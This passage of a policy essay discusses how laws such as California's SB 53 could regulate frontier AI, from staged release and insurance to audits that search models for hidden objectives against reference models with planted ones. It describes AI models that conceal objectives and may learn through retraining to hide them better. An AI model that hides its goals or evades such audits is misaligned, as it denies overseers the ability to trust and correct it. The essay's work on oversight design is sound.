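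SB 53 lets whistleblowers sue a company that violates their rights and recover their legal fees, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymised yearly summary of whistleblowers' reports (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). These summaries may be the first public sign of whether staff see gaps between the frameworks and what the companies do.

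Under staged release, a developer offers a model to a small group before everyone else. OpenAI did something like this in 2019, when it published successively larger versions of GPT-2 over nine months. If the first users hold a million conversations, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 would probably happen about ten times while few people were exposed. A failure that occurs once in ten million would have only about a 10 per cent chance of happening. Staged release would also give a regulator some of the evidence from public use that made METR more confident about Opus 4.6. Staged release works only if the developer can withdraw the model, which is impossible once anyone can download the weights.

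Compulsory insurance makes sure that a developer held liable for harm can pay for at least some of it, and gives the insurer a reason to inspect the company. American law requires the operators of nuclear plants to carry $500 million of cover per site and to share larger losses through an industry pool. An AI insurer would find it harder to set a price. In one example, estimates of the probability of a $10 billion loss put its expected cost anywhere from $1 million to $1 billion. If those were annual figures, a premium near the top would amount to a ban for most companies, and one near the bottom would hardly change their behaviour.

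### Policing what companies say

Officials can check a developer's statements about a model even if they can't check the model itself. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American law against unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. A subpoena demands evidence but does not accuse the recipient of wrongdoing. The FTC wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

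In a 1972 case about Un-Burn, a sunburn treatment made by Pfizer, the FTC held that a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim about a product before making the claim. This rule suits unverifiable claims well because the FTC can ask what evidence the company had and doesn't have to prove that the product fails. A developer that advertised that its model "has no hidden objectives" would need evidence strong enough to support that, and nobody has any. It would need only the test records to say "our tests found no hidden objectives".

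State governments are using similar laws. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI answers that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". A court can compare the company's public statements with its internal documents and real conversations without having to form a view of the model's goals. But these suits come after the alleged harms, which include encouraging delusions and suicide.

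Consumer law mainly covers statements that influence customers, which may not include a technical report on catastrophic risk. SB 53 covers such reports with its own ban on false or misleading statements. For example, Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 has a subsection headed "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals". That heading publicly claims that such goals are absent, and the Attorney General could ask what supports the claim. Anthropic could answer, probably correctly, that the report lays out its evidence and that SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

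Companies may respond to a law that polices their statements by claiming less. ARI, an advocacy group, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that a company could comply by publishing, in effect, "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". A modest claim is better than a false one, since customers and legislators can react to it. But it doesn't make the model safer, so the law also needs to impose some minimum duties.

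### Telling readers what a test can show

Governments also encourage overstatement when their laws treat passing a test as proof of something the test can't measure. Seth and Sankarapu propose that legal texts state what each kind of evidence can establish. For example, a law would state that tests of outputs cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, and would set a different standard for that claim than for claims about bias or capabilities.

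This would take almost no effort and would make it harder for a company to present a passed test as certification that its model is aligned. It would also help judges, who might otherwise assume that the legislature chose a test because it worked.

Seth and Sankarapu also describe a voluntary trial of evidence from inside the model. The developer must claim that its model reliably behaves a certain way in a given context, for instance that it refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. An outside verifier sets minimum scores in advance, including an AUROC of at least 0.95 for a probe. It then repeats the developer's analysis inside a secured computer to keep the weights secret, and publishes the result even if the analysis fails. Seth and Sankarapu think parts of this are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but not yet for the largest ones.

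Requiring each claim to name a behaviour and a context is a useful constraint for anyone drafting a law. It also excludes the claim that worries people most, that a model "has no hidden objectives", because that claim names neither. The trial could show whether internal evidence makes narrow claims more reliable, but it would not let a verifier check the broad one.

### Will modest rules become permanent?

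People who want stronger protection fear that a weak law will satisfy the public and stay in force for decades. Seth and Sankarapu expect that once governments accept weak evidence, later laws will copy it. ARI worries most about Congress, which can take years to amend a law even when its members agree, so it opposes copying SB 53 into federal law without giving an agency the power to update it.

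California's experience supports this fear in one respect. The last version of SB 1047 would have required an agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer. Under the enacted version, the Department of Technology only makes yearly recommendations, the first due by 1 January 2027, and any change is left to the legislature. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered, which is a sensible criterion, but the definition stays the same if legislators ignore its advice. Even Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which praises the law's modest scope, says the law's value depends partly on keeping the definition of "frontier" up to date.

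The fear looks exaggerated in another respect. Less than 14 months after Newsom signed SB 53, his administration recommended much stronger rules, including the power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. An early law also produces records and puts officials in place that a later law can use. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 largely on those grounds. But it took a serious incident to prompt the recommendations, and they are not yet law.

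Drafters can reduce the danger by planning for later changes in the first law. The law can set a review date, when legislators must reconsider it, or an expiry date, when it lapses unless they vote to renew it. It can also include a clause that tightens a rule automatically. For example, a compute threshold could be divided each January by the measured annual gain in training efficiency. The threshold would then depend heavily on that measurement. After three years, a threefold annual gain would divide it by 27, and a sixfold gain would divide it by 216.

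An upgrade clause makes a better test compulsory once someone has validated it. The law has to define "validated", or companies and officials will argue about what it means. One definition could require two independent laboratories to run the test on models with planted objectives and on clean ones, without knowing which is which. To be 95 per cent confident that the test finds at least 95 per cent of planted objectives, a laboratory would have to test 59 models with planted objectives and find every one, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. *AuditBench* has only 56 models. The laboratory would also have to test 59 clean models without a false alarm to be equally confident that the false alarm rate is at most 5 per cent. Even a perfect score would show only that the test finds objectives like the planted ones, so the agency should be able to suspend a test that misses a real one.

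Legislators can still repeal or postpone an upgrade clause, as Congress postponed its limits on car exhaust. But they would have to act to keep the rule weak, which takes no action in California today.

### One clause, redrafted

The starting point is "The developer shall certify that the model has no hidden objectives."

The first change is to regulate the search instead of the model, with a clause such as "The developer shall search the model for hidden objectives before release." An inspector could then find a breach by asking for the records. But a developer could comply by asking the model a few questions, so the clause also has to specify who searches, what access they get and how long they have. METR had ten working days with Claude Opus 5.5 for a narrower purpose, so 30 working days would be a reasonable minimum.

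The evaluator should also run the same search on reference models, some with planted objectives and some without, and publish its error rate. A clean result is much stronger evidence from an evaluator that found nine out of ten planted objectives than from one that found three.

The last question is what follows. If the evaluator finds good evidence of a hidden objective, the obvious rule is that the developer must remove it before release. That would bring back the original problem, because nobody can confirm the removal, and retraining may only teach the model to hide the objective better. It is safer to block that model and everything trained from it, unless a second evaluator shows that the evidence has another explanation. If the search finds nothing or is inconclusive, somebody has to bear the remaining risk. This version allows a staged release:

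> Before releasing a covered model, the developer must give an evaluator appointed by the agency the access listed in Schedule 1 for at least 30 working days. The evaluator must search the model for hidden objectives using the methods in Schedule 2, run the same search on reference models without knowing which contain planted objectives, and publish both results. If the evaluator reports specific evidence of a hidden objective, the developer must not release the model, or any model trained from it, unless a second evaluator appointed by the agency shows that the evidence has another explanation. Otherwise, the developer may release the model in the stages set out in Schedule 3. No one may present a clean result as proof that a model has no hidden objective. The agency must add to Schedule 2 any method that meets the validation standard in Schedule 4.

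An official can use dates, access logs, published reports and user numbers to detect a breach of almost any sentence in the rule. Deciding what counts as "specific evidence" still requires judgment, but the evaluator must put that judgment in writing, and the reference models show how far to trust it.

The new clause gives considerably less protection than the original. The best tool in *AuditBench* missed the planted behaviour in 42 per cent of runs, so a search of similar quality could let through about two in five models with a hidden objective of that kind, and perhaps more if the objective had arisen by accident. An unclear result also now leads to a limited release instead of a refusal. An official who applied the original wording literally would have stopped every model, safe or not.
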